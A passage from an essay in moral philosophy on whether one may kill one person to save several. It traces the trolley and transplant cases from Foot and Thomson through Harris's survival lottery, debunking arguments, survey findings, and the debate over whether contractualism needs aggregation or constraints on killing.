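# Killing One Person to Save Several, and Whether Contractualism Can Forbid It

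## The cases and the terms of the argument

Moral philosophers have long asked when, if ever, someone may kill one person because that is the only way to save several others. Most people's answers depend on the details. They think a surgeon may not kill a healthy person to give the organs to five dying patients, yet many of them think it acceptable to turn a runaway trolley (a tram) away from five people and onto one. Philosophers use such cases to test general theories of right and wrong. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good that results, seem committed to approving of the surgeon's killing. Contractualists, who look for principles that one could justify to each person separately, hope to show that it is wrong. Their critics doubt that they can do so and still let the number of lives count in other cases.

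### Where the cases came from

The trolley cases began as a side matter in an argument about abortion. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, traces them to an article that the Oxford-based philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967, the year the United Kingdom legalised abortion. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) examined a principle that Catholic writers relied on. According to this doctrine, one may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may not aim at as an end or a means. Its defenders used it to explain why a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die, but may not crush a child's skull to save a woman in labour. Foot wanted to know whether we need the doctrine, so she looked for cases outside abortion in which the numbers are the same and our reactions differ.

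One of Foot's examples is a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent person and having that person executed. Foot compared the judge with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at the framing. The corruption of justice does not fully explain that reaction, because, as she observed, we are still horrified if a private individual kills the innocent person and passes him off as the criminal.

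Foot also gave a medical example. A doctor is about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug, without which the patient will die. Five more patients then arrive, each of whom could survive on a fifth of that dose. "We feel bound to let one man die rather than many," Foot wrote, and so the doctor should keep the drug for the five. This is the original Rescue case, and nobody in it kills anybody, since the patient who goes without the drug dies of an illness. Foot then asked why we do not feel entitled to kill someone for "spare parts", or to make a serum from the body, when that death would also save several people. Foot's answer, in brief, was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to bring them aid.

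The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made these comparisons a subject of their own. Lillehammer's history of the debate, *The Trolley Problem*, traces the name "the trolley problem" to Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), where she asked why a driver may turn a trolley to save five while a surgeon may not cut up a healthy person to save five. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Thomson described the surgeon's case, Transplant, more fully. The surgeon is so skilled that transplanted organs always take. Two patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart, and all five will die today without them. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate.

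Foot's driver must choose between killing five people and killing one, because if he does nothing he still drives the trolley into the five. This surgeon kills no one if he does nothing, though he lets five die. Thomson removed this difference by replacing the driver, in 1976 with a passenger who takes over after the driver dies of shock, and in 1985 with a bystander out for a stroll. In the 1985 version, Switch, the driver has seen five workmen ahead, tried the brakes without effect and fainted. The bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a spur of track, where one workman cannot get clear in time. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch, but she did not think that morality requires it, and she noticed that some people felt a lingering discomfort at the idea.

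In Footbridge, the agent stands on a bridge over a track with no spur and knows that only a very heavy weight will stop the trolley. The only one available is a fat man leaning over the railing, and a small shove would send him into the trolley's path. He would die and the five workmen would live. Again, everyone Thomson asked said the agent may not push him. The case is useful partly because it involves no surgeon or judge. Lillehammer notes that this removes the complications of professional roles, so nobody can attribute the verdict to the special duties of doctors. The verdict also does not seem to depend on touching the victim. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) imagines a button that works a device to topple the man off the bridge, and finds pressing it just as impermissible.

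### Loop, and the cases side by side

The surgeon seems to use the young man, and the person on the bridge seems to use the fat man, but the bystander in Switch seems to use nobody. Thomson tried out a test to make this exact. An agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person vanished just beforehand. The surgeon could not save the five without the young man, because there would be no organs to transplant. The bystander could still save the five by turning the trolley if the workman on the spur vanished.

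Thomson devised Loop to challenge this idea. In this case, the side track circles round and rejoins the main one. If the trolley goes straight on, it kills the five workmen, who are thin but whose bodies together would stop it before it reached the sixth man. If the bystander turns it, it kills the sixth man, who is fat enough to stop it by himself before it reaches the five. Without him there, the turned trolley would come round the loop and hit the five anyway, so the bystander needs his body, just as the surgeon needs the young man's. Thomson still thought the bystander may turn the trolley, since a few extra yards of track could hardly make a major moral difference, although she reported that some people felt more uneasy here than in Switch. She also rejected the suggestion that if turning the trolley uses the one to save the five, leaving it alone uses the five to save the one, on the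 ground that an agent who does nothing uses nobody.

The table applies her test in its fifth column.

| Case | Who dies if the agent goes ahead | Who lives | Does the agent kill? | Is the victim a means? | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | The patient who needs the whole dose | Five patients who need a fifth each | No | No | Right, and many say required |
| Switch | One workman on the side track | Five workmen on the main track | Yes | No | Permissible |
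| Loop | One workman, whose body stops the trolley | Five workmen on the main track | Yes | Yes | Permissible, with more unease |
| Footbridge | The man on the bridge | Five workmen on the track | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Transplant | The healthy young man | Five patients who need organs | Yes | Yes | Wrong |

In every row, the choice is between five lives and one. Kamm stipulates that the one is the equal of each of the five in all morally relevant respects, which rules out any appeal to age or guilt. Philosophers also stipulate that the outcomes are certain. Foot admitted that this is unlike life, where the lone workman might save himself by clinging to the tunnel wall as the tram went past. If he did, the driver would not then kill him, whereas the judge would have to make sure that the innocent person died. Philosophers make the cases artificial so that one theory permits what another forbids,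 and Kamm compares them to scientific experiments. Since the number of deaths is the same in Transplant and Switch, a theory that treats them differently has to do so on some other basis.

Neither of the two obvious explanations in the table matches the verdicts. Killing distinguishes Rescue from the other cases, but it does not distinguish Switch from Transplant. Using someone as a means does distinguish Switch from Transplant, but it groups Loop with Transplant, which is a mistake, at least for those who share Thomson's judgement about Loop. Another of Foot's cases shows that a killing can be wrong even when nobody is used as a means. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. The staff may not make the gas, even though that patient's death would play no part in saving the five. There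 are finer explanations, including Thomson's own, which appeals to rights.

Some philosophers reject these verdicts. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose reply followed Foot's article in the same journal, saw nothing wrong with giving the whole dose to the single patient. The drug would have gone to someone who needed it, and none of the five could say that the doctor owed it to him. Thomson later rejected her own judgement about Switch. According to Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, by 2008 she despaired of explaining why one may turn the trolley but not push the man, and concluded that turning it was wrong too. One of her arguments, which Kamm sets out and resists, adds a third option in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto a track where he himself is standing. Someone who could do a good deed by sacrificing his own life, and declines to, may not sacrifice another person instead.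 He is not morally required to give up his life, so he should let the five die. The argument then extends to the ordinary case, in which he cannot sacrifice himself.

Garrett (2017), in *Trolleys, Transplants and Other Dangerous Things*, revises in the other direction. Garrett examines five proposed differences between Transplant and Switch, finds that none holds up, and concludes that the surgeon may kill. Both revisions are consistent, but each has a drawback. Thomson's would make the theorist's task easier, since a theory could then forbid killing in both Switch and Transplant, but it would not resolve the Rescue case, where a doctor with one dose still has to decide whether five patients matter more than one. Counting opinions would not settle who is right either. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of course notes on moral psychology, distinguishes the question of why people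 judge the driver and the surgeon differently from the question of why the driver may act and the surgeon may not. The theories below address the second question, about what one may do.

### Utilitarianism, contractualism, aggregation and constraints

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Utilitarians judge consequences by the good and bad in them, such as pleasure and suffering, and count everyone's equally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* distinguishes act utilitarians, who assess the effects of the individual act, from rule utilitarians, who assess the effects of a type of act. In Transplant, an act utilitarian compares what happens if this surgeon operates today with what happens if the young man goes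 home. A rule utilitarian compares a world in which surgeons generally kill for organs with one in which they do not, and may reach a different answer.

Aggregation means adding up benefits or harms to different people and letting the total decide. Anyone who says that the doctor should save the five because five deaths are worse than one is aggregating. One can instead compare losses one person at a time. All the cases in the table then look like ties, because each person would lose a life, so none of the five stands to lose more than the one does.

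Contractualism, as the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon formulated it, is the view that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid it. In a broader sense, the word also covers John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Scanlon's version appeals to people who want to condemn the surgeon because it treats objections as belonging to individuals. The young man can object on his own behalf to a principle that lets surgeons take his organs, however many people would benefit from his death. Philosophers still dispute whether contractualists can keep objections individual in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism has a section on whether the theory can avoid aggregation.

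A constraint is a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would produce the better outcome. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) add in *Deontological ethics* that constraints do not stem from special relationships such as those between parent and child. A constraint on killing would therefore protect the young man even against a complete stranger. Kamm stresses that a constraint has priority over the greater good, which we may pursue only in ways that respect the constraint, and is not just a strong consideration to be weighed against others. Some hold that certain constraints are absolute, as Catholic moral theology has traditionally held of intentionally killing the innocent. Others, as Rawling describes them in *Deontology*, accept a constraint only up to a threshold, and think the prohibition no longer holds when the harm to be prevented is great enough.

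The question is whether any of these theories can forbid Transplant without also forbidding Switch or the rescue of the greater number. Rosenberg (2000), in *Contractarianism and the “Trolley” Problem*, explains why this is hard. The most obvious principle behind the verdict on the trolley is that one may kill one person to save five, and the principle behind the verdict on the surgeon is that one may not. If killing is always forbidden, the surgeon may not operate, but the bystander in Switch may not turn the trolley either. If only the number of lives matters, both may act. Contractualists face the difficulty even in Rescue, where nobody is killed. If they compare losses only one person at a time, they have no evident reason to give the drug to the five. If they let the five patients' claims add up, they must explain why the claims of the surgeon's five patients do not.

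## The transplant case as an objection to utilitarianism

Critics of utilitarianism use Transplant as a counterexample. Their argument has three premises (lines 1, 2 and 4) and two conclusions.

1. If utilitarianism is true, an agent must always do whatever leads to the best total outcome.
2. In Transplant, killing the young man leads to the best total outcome, because five people live and one dies.
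3. So, if utilitarianism is true, the surgeon must kill the young man.
4. The surgeon may not kill the young man.
5. So utilitarianism is false.

Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Line 3 is stronger than it may look. For a utilitarian, a surgeon who sends the young man home acts wrongly, because five people then die instead of one. This makes the critics' case easier to establish, since even someone who thinks that the surgeon may operate, but need not, has to reject utilitarianism.

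Utilitarians have questioned all three premises. Some deny that the killing would have the best outcome. Others judge rules instead of single acts. Still others accept that the surgeon should kill, or argue that our horror at the killing is poor evidence that it is wrong.

### Trust, secrecy and rules

A surgeon who killed a patient for his organs would find it hard to keep the killing secret. Once the news got out, people would avoid hospitals, and some would die of illnesses that a doctor could have caught in time. Let p be the probability that the news gets out, and D the number of extra deaths if it does. The operation saves four lives on balance but causes pD extra deaths on average, so it has the better expected outcome only if pD is less than 4. If the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, 400 extra deaths would cancel the gain. A scandal that frightened a whole country away from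 its doctors could easily cause more.

Critics answer by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, that the young man has no family, and that the five will certainly recover and live long lives. With p at zero, nothing offsets the net gain of four lives, so the utilitarian has to tell the surgeon to operate. The critics expect us to condemn the killing as firmly as before.

Utilitarians can object that no surgeon could ever know all this. People who convince themselves that a murder will be undetectable and beneficial are usually wrong, so a surgeon who reaches that conclusion should distrust it and refuse. This is good advice for real surgeons, but the critics asked what would be right if the facts were as they describe them, and in that case the utilitarian still has to approve of the killing. The critics also think that the appeal to public trust misidentifies why the killing is wrong.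 If the trouble is that it scares other patients, then the killing is worse in a town where people gossip more, and the young man's own death is just a loss outweighed by the five lives saved.

Rule utilitarians can forbid the operation without calculating its particular effects, because they expect a general rule against killing patients to have better results than one that lets surgeons kill for organs. On their view, the surgeon must refuse even on the rare occasion when killing would do more good. Act utilitarians can make a similar argument about character. The best surgeons may be those who could never bring themselves to kill a patient, because that aversion saves many lives over a career, even if it leads to four more deaths in one freak case.

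The reply about character explains why we should admire a surgeon who refuses, but it does not meet the objection, because the act utilitarian must still say that the refusal was wrong. Rule utilitarians do reach the verdict that most people want. But they recommend the rule for the good it does, so they have difficulty explaining why the surgeon should follow it when breaking it would do more good. Critics call following the rule in such cases rule worship. A rule utilitarian could add an exception for killings that are secret and certain to save more lives, but that would permit the surgeon in the amended example to operate. With enough exceptions of this kind, rule utilitarians would give the same verdicts as act utilitarians.

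Rule utilitarians have a good answer to the point about exceptions. People have to learn a rule before they can follow it, so a general permission to kill in secret would become known even if each killing stayed hidden, and patients who knew of it would have good reason to avoid hospitals. The best public rule may well be a flat prohibition. But the prohibition then depends on what people happen to fear. If a public rule permitted killing for organs, caused little fear and saved more lives than it took, rule utilitarians would have to support it. John Harris designed such a rule in "The Survival Lottery" (1975).

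### Harris's survival lottery

In *The Survival Lottery*, John Harris (1975) imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Two patients are dying. Y needs a new heart and Z needs new lungs. If the hospital had spare organs and the doctors withheld them, we would say that Y and Z died because the doctors refused to save them. The hospital has none, so the doctors say they can do nothing. Y and Z disagree, because the doctors could kill A, a healthy person whose organs would save them both.

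The doctors think that their duty not to kill is stricter than their duty to save life. Y and Z agree that it is wrong to kill the innocent, but point out that they are as innocent as A. They argue that giving A a right to protection at their expense just means preferring the lives of the fortunate to those of the unfortunate. They add that a doctor who lets a patient die by refusing treatment has killed that patient "as sure as shooting".

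The doctors might answer that they are responsible for a death only if they ought to have prevented it by the means available, and that nobody ought to kill an innocent person. Harris thinks that this assumes what the doctors need to show, which is that they ought not to kill one person even when two will otherwise die. If they ought to kill him, then by refusing they become responsible for two deaths. So the doctors cannot assume that letting Y and Z die is the innocent option, because it needs as much justification as killing A.

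Y and Z concede that doctors should not drag passers-by off the street, which would cause terror and give doctors far too much power. They propose instead a lottery in which everyone receives a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and natural deaths have not supplied the organs, a central computer picks a suitable donor at random, and doctors kill that person. Harris expects that people would use a euphemism, perhaps saying that citizens are called upon to "give life" to others. Programmers could adjust the draw to keep a good balance of ages in the population. Patients who had ruined their own organs by smoking or drinking could not receive organs through the lottery.

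The scheme would save more people than it kills. If each donor saves two patients, fifty donors die for every hundred people who would otherwise die without an organ. If each donor saves five, only twenty do. Everyone's chance of reaching old age might therefore rise, although contractualists dispute whether a better chance in advance can justify the killing to the person selected.

Harris considers many objections to the lottery. People might live in dread of being chosen, but he replies that the risk could be smaller than that of dying on the roads, which few of us dread. To those who say that the lottery treats individuals as interchangeable units, Y and Z would ask why A's individuality deserves more respect than theirs. Others would accuse the organisers of playing God, but Harris argues that people who could change what happens and choose not to are also deciding what happens. He accepts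 that fetching unwilling donors would distress everyone involved, but dying of organ failure is also distressing, and fewer people would die with the lottery.

Another suggestion is to limit the lottery to the sick. The doctors could kill Y to save Z, or Z to save Y, and the same number of people would live. Since both are going to die anyway, a draw between them seems to leave neither of them worse off. Y and Z reply that they are going to die anyway only if society rejects the wider lottery. Once it is running, they have the same chance of dying as everybody else, so a draw limited to the sick would treat their lives as counting for less.

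Harris finds an objection from self-defence more promising. If I may kill A to save Y and Z, then A may kill me to save two other people, and I can support the lottery only if I accept both. Many people feel that nobody should have to lay down their life for others. But Y and Z claim the same right of self-defence, and say that if the doctors leave them to die, someone else lives on "over their dead bodies". Harris also finds it somewhat paradoxical to appeal to self-defence against a scheme that would improve each person's chance of survival. He admits that the lottery would make saintliness compulsory. He imagines a planet whose people run such a lottery and might well regard anyone who tries to escape the draw as a murderer, and he thinks we could respect their morality.

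A further dispute concerns intention. Hanink, a critic quoted in Harris (1978), thought that Y and Z cannot have A killed without intentionally seeking A's death, whereas a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without seeking theirs. Harris had anticipated this objection in 1975, replying that Y and Z want only a couple of A's organs and would be delighted if artificial ones would do. Garrett gives the surgeon in Transplant the same excuse. Foot had already imagined cave explorers who dynamite a fat man stuck in the entrance and then say that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. The excuse is unconvincing, because if it worked, hardly anyone would ever intend a death.

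Harris's argument is most effective against people who think that the word "killing" settles the matter. He shows that the doctors need a reason for treating A's death differently from the deaths of Y and Z, but not that they lack one, and Foot's distinction between injuring and failing to aid is one candidate. He also equates refusing to save people with killing them, which is hard to accept because it implies that Thomson's young man, who declines to give up his organs, kills five people by going home from his check-up. Harris allows that Y and Z might have no answer to someone who simply insists on the intuition that the lottery is wrong.

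Two years later another utilitarian, Singer (1977), rejected the scheme for a different reason in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*. He agreed with Harris about killing and letting die, and thought that making the lottery voluntary, as a kind of mutual benefit society, would remove the charge of unfairness. But he objected that members would have less reason to look after themselves. A member could eat rich food without worrying about his heart, because when it failed he could have a healthier person's. Unhealthy members might even be less likely to be chosen as donors, since doctors have little use for worn-out organs.

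Harris wanted to exclude people who had brought their illness on themselves, but Singer thought that nobody could apply this rule fairly, because diet, driving, sport and choice of job all affect how long organs last. The organisers would have to either let imprudent people benefit from the lottery, which would worsen the community's health and lead to more deaths, or police almost everything that members did. Singer concluded that the lottery cannot be justified on utilitarian grounds.

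This is a real difficulty for the lottery as a public rule. It helps the rule utilitarian but not the act utilitarian faced with Transplant, because one secret operation would not change anyone's diet. Even against the lottery, the objection works only because people can damage their own organs. If organs failed only because of inherited disease, there would be no carelessness to encourage, and Singer would need a different objection.

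### Reasons to distrust the verdict

Singer later questioned the origin of judgements such as the premise that the surgeon may not kill. Philosophers often criticise a moral theory by showing that it conflicts with our intuitions, or immediate judgements about cases. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argued that if these intuitions are a residue of our evolutionary history, it is unclear why they should have any authority. This is called a debunking argument, because it explains why we hold a belief without giving us a reason to think it true.

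Singer (2007), in *Should we trust our moral intuitions*, argued that evolution may explain why we recoil from pushing a man off a bridge but feel little about throwing a switch. Pushing is a way of harming people that has existed for most of our evolutionary history, while throwing a switch is recent. Singer saw no ethical significance in this difference. He held that killing people with bombs is no better than clubbing them to death, and that one death is a lesser tragedy than five however it comes about.

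In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode to explain how the mind produces these judgements. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are fast but inflexible. Manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slower but can adapt to new circumstances. As Dale (2020) reconstructs the argument in *Neurons and normativity*, Greene thinks we should trust manual mode more when a problem is unfamiliar. He also thinks neuroscience has traced consequentialist judgements to manual mode and judgements based on rights and duties to the automatic settings. He concludes that we should give more weight to consequentialist judgements.

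Greene also suspects that philosophers react to a case first and invent their reasons afterwards. His *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among pairs of tights laid out in a row. They explained their choices by the knit or the sheerness, but the pairs were identical, and people tended to prefer those on the right. A theory of rights might likewise be an elaborate explanation of a reaction that has some other cause.

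Debunking arguments have two general weaknesses. First, the claim that the method of killing does not matter is a moral judgement, which brain scans cannot establish. Second, the belief that five deaths are worse than one is also an intuition, and evolution may equally have given it to us. Singer needs a reason to trust that intuition while discarding the rest.

These arguments are also hard to apply to Transplant. The surgeon touches his victim, but it is hard to believe that the killing would become acceptable if he operated by remote control. Greene's point about unfamiliar problems does not fit the case neatly either. Transplant surgery is new, but the temptation to kill an innocent person for the benefit of others is very old. Dale devotes a whole article to criticizing Greene's notion of unfamiliarity.

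Utilitarians can explain the reaction to Transplant without any neuroscience. Murder nearly always does great harm, so children who learn to abhor it acquire a useful habit, which still operates in the rare cases where a murder would do good. This explanation is plausible, but we would need the same habit if murder were wrong even in those cases, so it does not favour either side.

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford ethicist, thought the problem with Transplant was its hospital setting. Writing on the university's Practical Ethics blog after Kamm's lectures at Oxford in October 2013, he called it a "dirty example" because readers come to it thinking that doctors must not kill their patients, that people with failing organs are old or to blame for their illness, and that one killing will lead to others. He proposed a case without these associations, called Epidemic, in which a highly contagious disease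 will eventually infect everyone and make them unconscious. One person in six mounts an immune response and recovers, and the other five die within days.

In a case Savulescu discusses, doctors can tell on the second day of an infection, while everyone infected is still unconscious, who will recover. Draining all the blood from one such person would kill that person but provide enough antibodies to save five others. Nobody can know in advance who will be immune. Each person has a one in six chance of surviving if the policy is to do nothing, and a five in six chance if the policy is to extract the blood. Savulescu would choose extraction, and he thinks both consequentialists and contractualists should too. He calls this the hardest case of killing one to save five, and infers that if killing is permissible here, it is permissible in all the others.

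Savulescu's readers mainly raised objections about consent. One asked why people should not each choose, before falling ill, whether to join an extraction scheme. Most would join for the better odds, and the doctors would then kill nobody who had refused. Another reader doubted that the judgement about Epidemic extends to other cases, and described a disease that has infected only six people in one hospital room. It seemed less clear there that killing one to save five is permissible, and the reader suspected that the threat to all humanity in Epidemic had influenced the original judgement.

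Both objections have force. Epidemic removes some distractions, but it also removes a feature that matters to critics of utilitarianism, a victim who was not already in danger and who refuses. The young man in Transplant is healthy, is safe until the surgeon picks him out, and has said no, whereas everyone in Epidemic faces the same danger and stands to gain from the policy in advance. People might accept extraction in Epidemic because the danger is shared, not because the hospital setting no longer distracts them.

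### What surveys and experiments have found

Thomson reported that everyone she asked condemned the surgeon. Two later surveys put trolley cases to far larger groups, large enough to show how widely people share the verdicts. Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used answers to the classic trolley cases from 70,000 visitors to a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. The table combines their results with the percentages in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

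| Survey | Question | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers | What ought one to do? | 63% switch, 13% don't | No main question | 22% push, 56% don't | No main question |
| Awad and colleagues | What should the man in blue do? | 81% divert | 72% divert | 51% push | No question |

The philosophers' figures include those who only lean towards an answer. Roughly a quarter of the philosophers gave some other response to each case. Among those who took a side on Footbridge, about five opposed pushing for every two who favoured it, which is a clear majority but not the unanimity that Thomson found. In the international survey, whose percentages are averages across countries, there was no majority against pushing.

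Awad and colleagues' respondents were not typical of their countries. They had chosen to visit the website, and of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Their youth may explain part of the result, since other data the researchers cite show acceptance of sacrifice in cases like Footbridge rising over several decades, to between 45 and 60 per cent of people born after 1990. The order of the three cases is more reliable than the percentages. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge.

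We cannot tell from that order where the judgements come from. Awad and colleagues prefer an explanation in terms of basic cognitive processes, but a 2025 paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, points out that they offer no evidence for it. The overall level of acceptance also varies a good deal, and was higher in countries where people can easily leave old friends and make new ones, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. The researchers suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which matters more where friendships are hard to replace. If so, some people may condemn the pushing partly to protect their reputations, which is the kind of influence a debunker looks for.

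Small communities differ in how much they favour the utilitarian answer. A 2024 review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua favoured it less than Canadians did. But *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a 2021 study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, found high acceptance of it.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested Singer's suspicion about physical contact more directly in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, which collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries. They compared cases in which the agent has to use bodily force against the victim with cases in which he does not. On a 1-to-9 acceptability scale, the need for force lowered the average rating of the trolley cases by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones. The main analysis excluded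 80.6 per cent of the participants, many because they already knew such dilemmas, but the effect remained when the researchers included them.

So ordinary judgements do respond to contact, unlike Kamm's judgement about the button, but contact explains only part of the reaction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees to rate cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Pushing a man off a bridge averaged 5.3, dropping him through a trapdoor with a lever averaged 4.5, and turning the trolley averaged 3.7. About half of the difference between pushing the man and turning the trolley remained when nobody touched the victim, so a debunker who appeals to contact has explained only the other half.

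That experiment mainly tested whether the order of the cases affects people's judgements. It does, and training in philosophy did not reduce the effect. Among all respondents, 24 per cent gave Switch and the pushing case the same rating when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when the pushing case came first. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics rated Switch and either the pushing or the trapdoor case, and the share who rated both the same was 26 per cent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effect, and neither did having a settled opinion beforehand.

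These results count against treating philosophers' intuitions as expert observations, but order affected some verdicts much more than others. The average rating of turning the trolley worsened from 3.2 to 4.2 when the case came second. The rating of pushing moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel 2012) describes a general pattern in which order changes judgements about acts that people normally accept, and only when a case with an unacceptable act comes immediately before. If order affects Transplant as little as it affects Footbridge, the premise that the surgeon may not kill is fairly safe from this kind of error. The judgement about Switch, from which Garrett argued that the surgeon may kill, is less stable.

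Intuitions about Loop are also unstable. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that more people accept turning the trolley in Loop if they have just considered Switch than if they have just considered pushing. They concluded that intuitions about Loop are doubtful as evidence. Thomson relied on Loop to reject the idea that the surgeon's act is wrong because it uses the young man as a means. If we set Loop aside, that explanation becomes available again.

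Only one of these research projects included a hospital case. Schwitzgebel (2013) reported further results from an earlier study in which about 270 philosophers and 670 other people with graduate degrees rated sacrifices involving a trolley, a motorboat, a burning building and a hospital. About 63 per cent of the philosophers gave Switch, Loop, the trapdoor and the push identical ratings, which Schwitzgebel found odd. The scale may be partly responsible, since it ran from morally good to morally bad, and a person can give two acts the same rating near its midpoint and still think that only one of them is permissible. He also gave no separate results for the hospital version, so we cannot learn from his figures how people judge a surgeon.

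We cannot learn this from the speedboat cases that Bago and colleagues used alongside their trolleys either. Apart from the veil-of-ignorance experiments, all these findings apply to Transplant only by analogy with Footbridge, and the analogy is loose. The surgeon has a duty to the young man as his patient, and the young man has explicitly refused, whereas nobody asks the man on the bridge. People may well condemn the surgeon more strongly than the person who pushes. Savulescu would attribute any such difference to the hospital setting, while the surgeon's critics would attribute it to the refusal. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same participants three cases: Transplant, a version of it in which the killer is not a doctor, and a version of Epidemic in which the immune person wakes up and refuses.

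## Two grounds for refusing to kill one to save five

People who condemn the surgeon in Transplant may have either of two reasons. They may deny that lives add up, and think that the deaths of the five patients are no worse than the death of the young man because no one suffers more than one death. Or they may accept that five deaths are worse than one, but think that a constraint on killing forbids the surgeon to kill the young man to prevent them. Critics who argue that anyone who condemns the surgeon must limit aggregation confuse these two reasons. A theory can limit aggregation, include a constraint on killing, do both, or do neither.

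| | No constraint on killing | A constraint on killing |
|---|---|---|
| Lives add up | The doctor should give the drug to the five. The surgeon should operate. | The doctor should give the drug to the five. The surgeon may not operate. |
| Lives do not add up | The numbers give the doctor no reason to favour the five. The surgeon may operate or refuse. | The numbers give the doctor no reason to favour the five. The surgeon may not operate. |

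Utilitarians belong in the top left cell. Most deontologists, meaning people who believe in constraints, belong in the top right, and their position is enough to refute the critics' claim as it stands. A doctor can give a scarce drug to five patients because five deaths are worse than one, and still refuse to kill a sixth person for his organs.

The bottom left cell is more surprising, because it shows that denying aggregation does not even protect the young man. It removes the surgeon's reason to kill him without supplying a reason not to. If his death is as bad as the other five together, the surgeon faces a tie and may settle it either way. He could even kill the young man to save a single patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontological ethics makes a similar point about trolleys. If the numbers do not count, a bystander has no reason to turn a trolley away from five workmen,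 but also no reason not to turn it from one workman onto five.

Limited aggregation, the milder view that harms add up only if each is serious enough, does not protect the young man either. Each of the five patients would lose exactly what he would, so their losses are serious enough on any version of the view. The case for forbidding Transplant therefore depends on the constraint, and the constraint's defenders have to explain why it applies to the surgeon but, as most people think, not to the bystander in Switch.

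### Duties, intentions and rights

Foot's explanation was that negative duties not to injure people are stricter than positive duties to aid them. The tram driver's negative duties conflict with each other, so he should kill as few people as he can. The doctor with the scarce drug has only positive duties, and should save as many people as possible. The surgeon may not breach a negative duty to the young man in order to carry out a positive duty to the five.

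This works well when the driver makes the choice. But a bystander is in the surgeon's position, so Foot's account implies that he may not turn the trolley. In 1985 Thomson took this as a reason to look for another account. By 2008 she had changed her mind about Switch, and according to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution. If the bystander may not turn the trolley, his case is like the surgeon's and there is no difference to explain. Oxford University Press's summary of her 2008 paper calls the trolley problem, on this view, a "nonproblem".

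Thomson argued that a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself may not turn it onto the workman instead, and she extended this verdict to Switch, where the bystander can't turn it onto himself. *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (Simkulet 2013) sets out her argument as a process of elimination. The extension to Switch is doubtful, because adding an option can make another option wrong. Suppose that a passer-by could enter a burning building, at great risk, and carry out the one child inside. She may do this, and she may also stay in the street. Now suppose that there are two children and she could carry out both at no extra risk. It would be wrong to go in and bring out only one, but it doesn't follow that saving one was wrong when there was only one to save. Similarly, sacrificing the workman may be indecent only when the bystander could have sacrificed himself. Kamm, who also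 discusses Thomson's return to the distinction between killing and letting die, is right to resist the conclusion about Switch.

Other deontologists keep the distinction between doing and allowing harm but draw the line in a different place. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, they treat several kinds of conduct as less than causing a death, including failing to save someone, helping another person to kill, hastening a death that is about to happen anyway, and redirecting an existing threat from many people to a few. The bystander redirects a threat in Switch and Loop, but the surgeon and the person who pushes the man off the bridge do not. This gives the common verdict in all four cases. It also explains why Foot's hospital may not manufacture the gas that would save five patients and poison another, since the fumes would be a new threat. But it is odd to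 deny that someone who steers a trolley into a man has caused his death. Such fine distinctions also encourage the kind of legalistic manoeuvre that the legal scholar Leo Katz calls "avoision".

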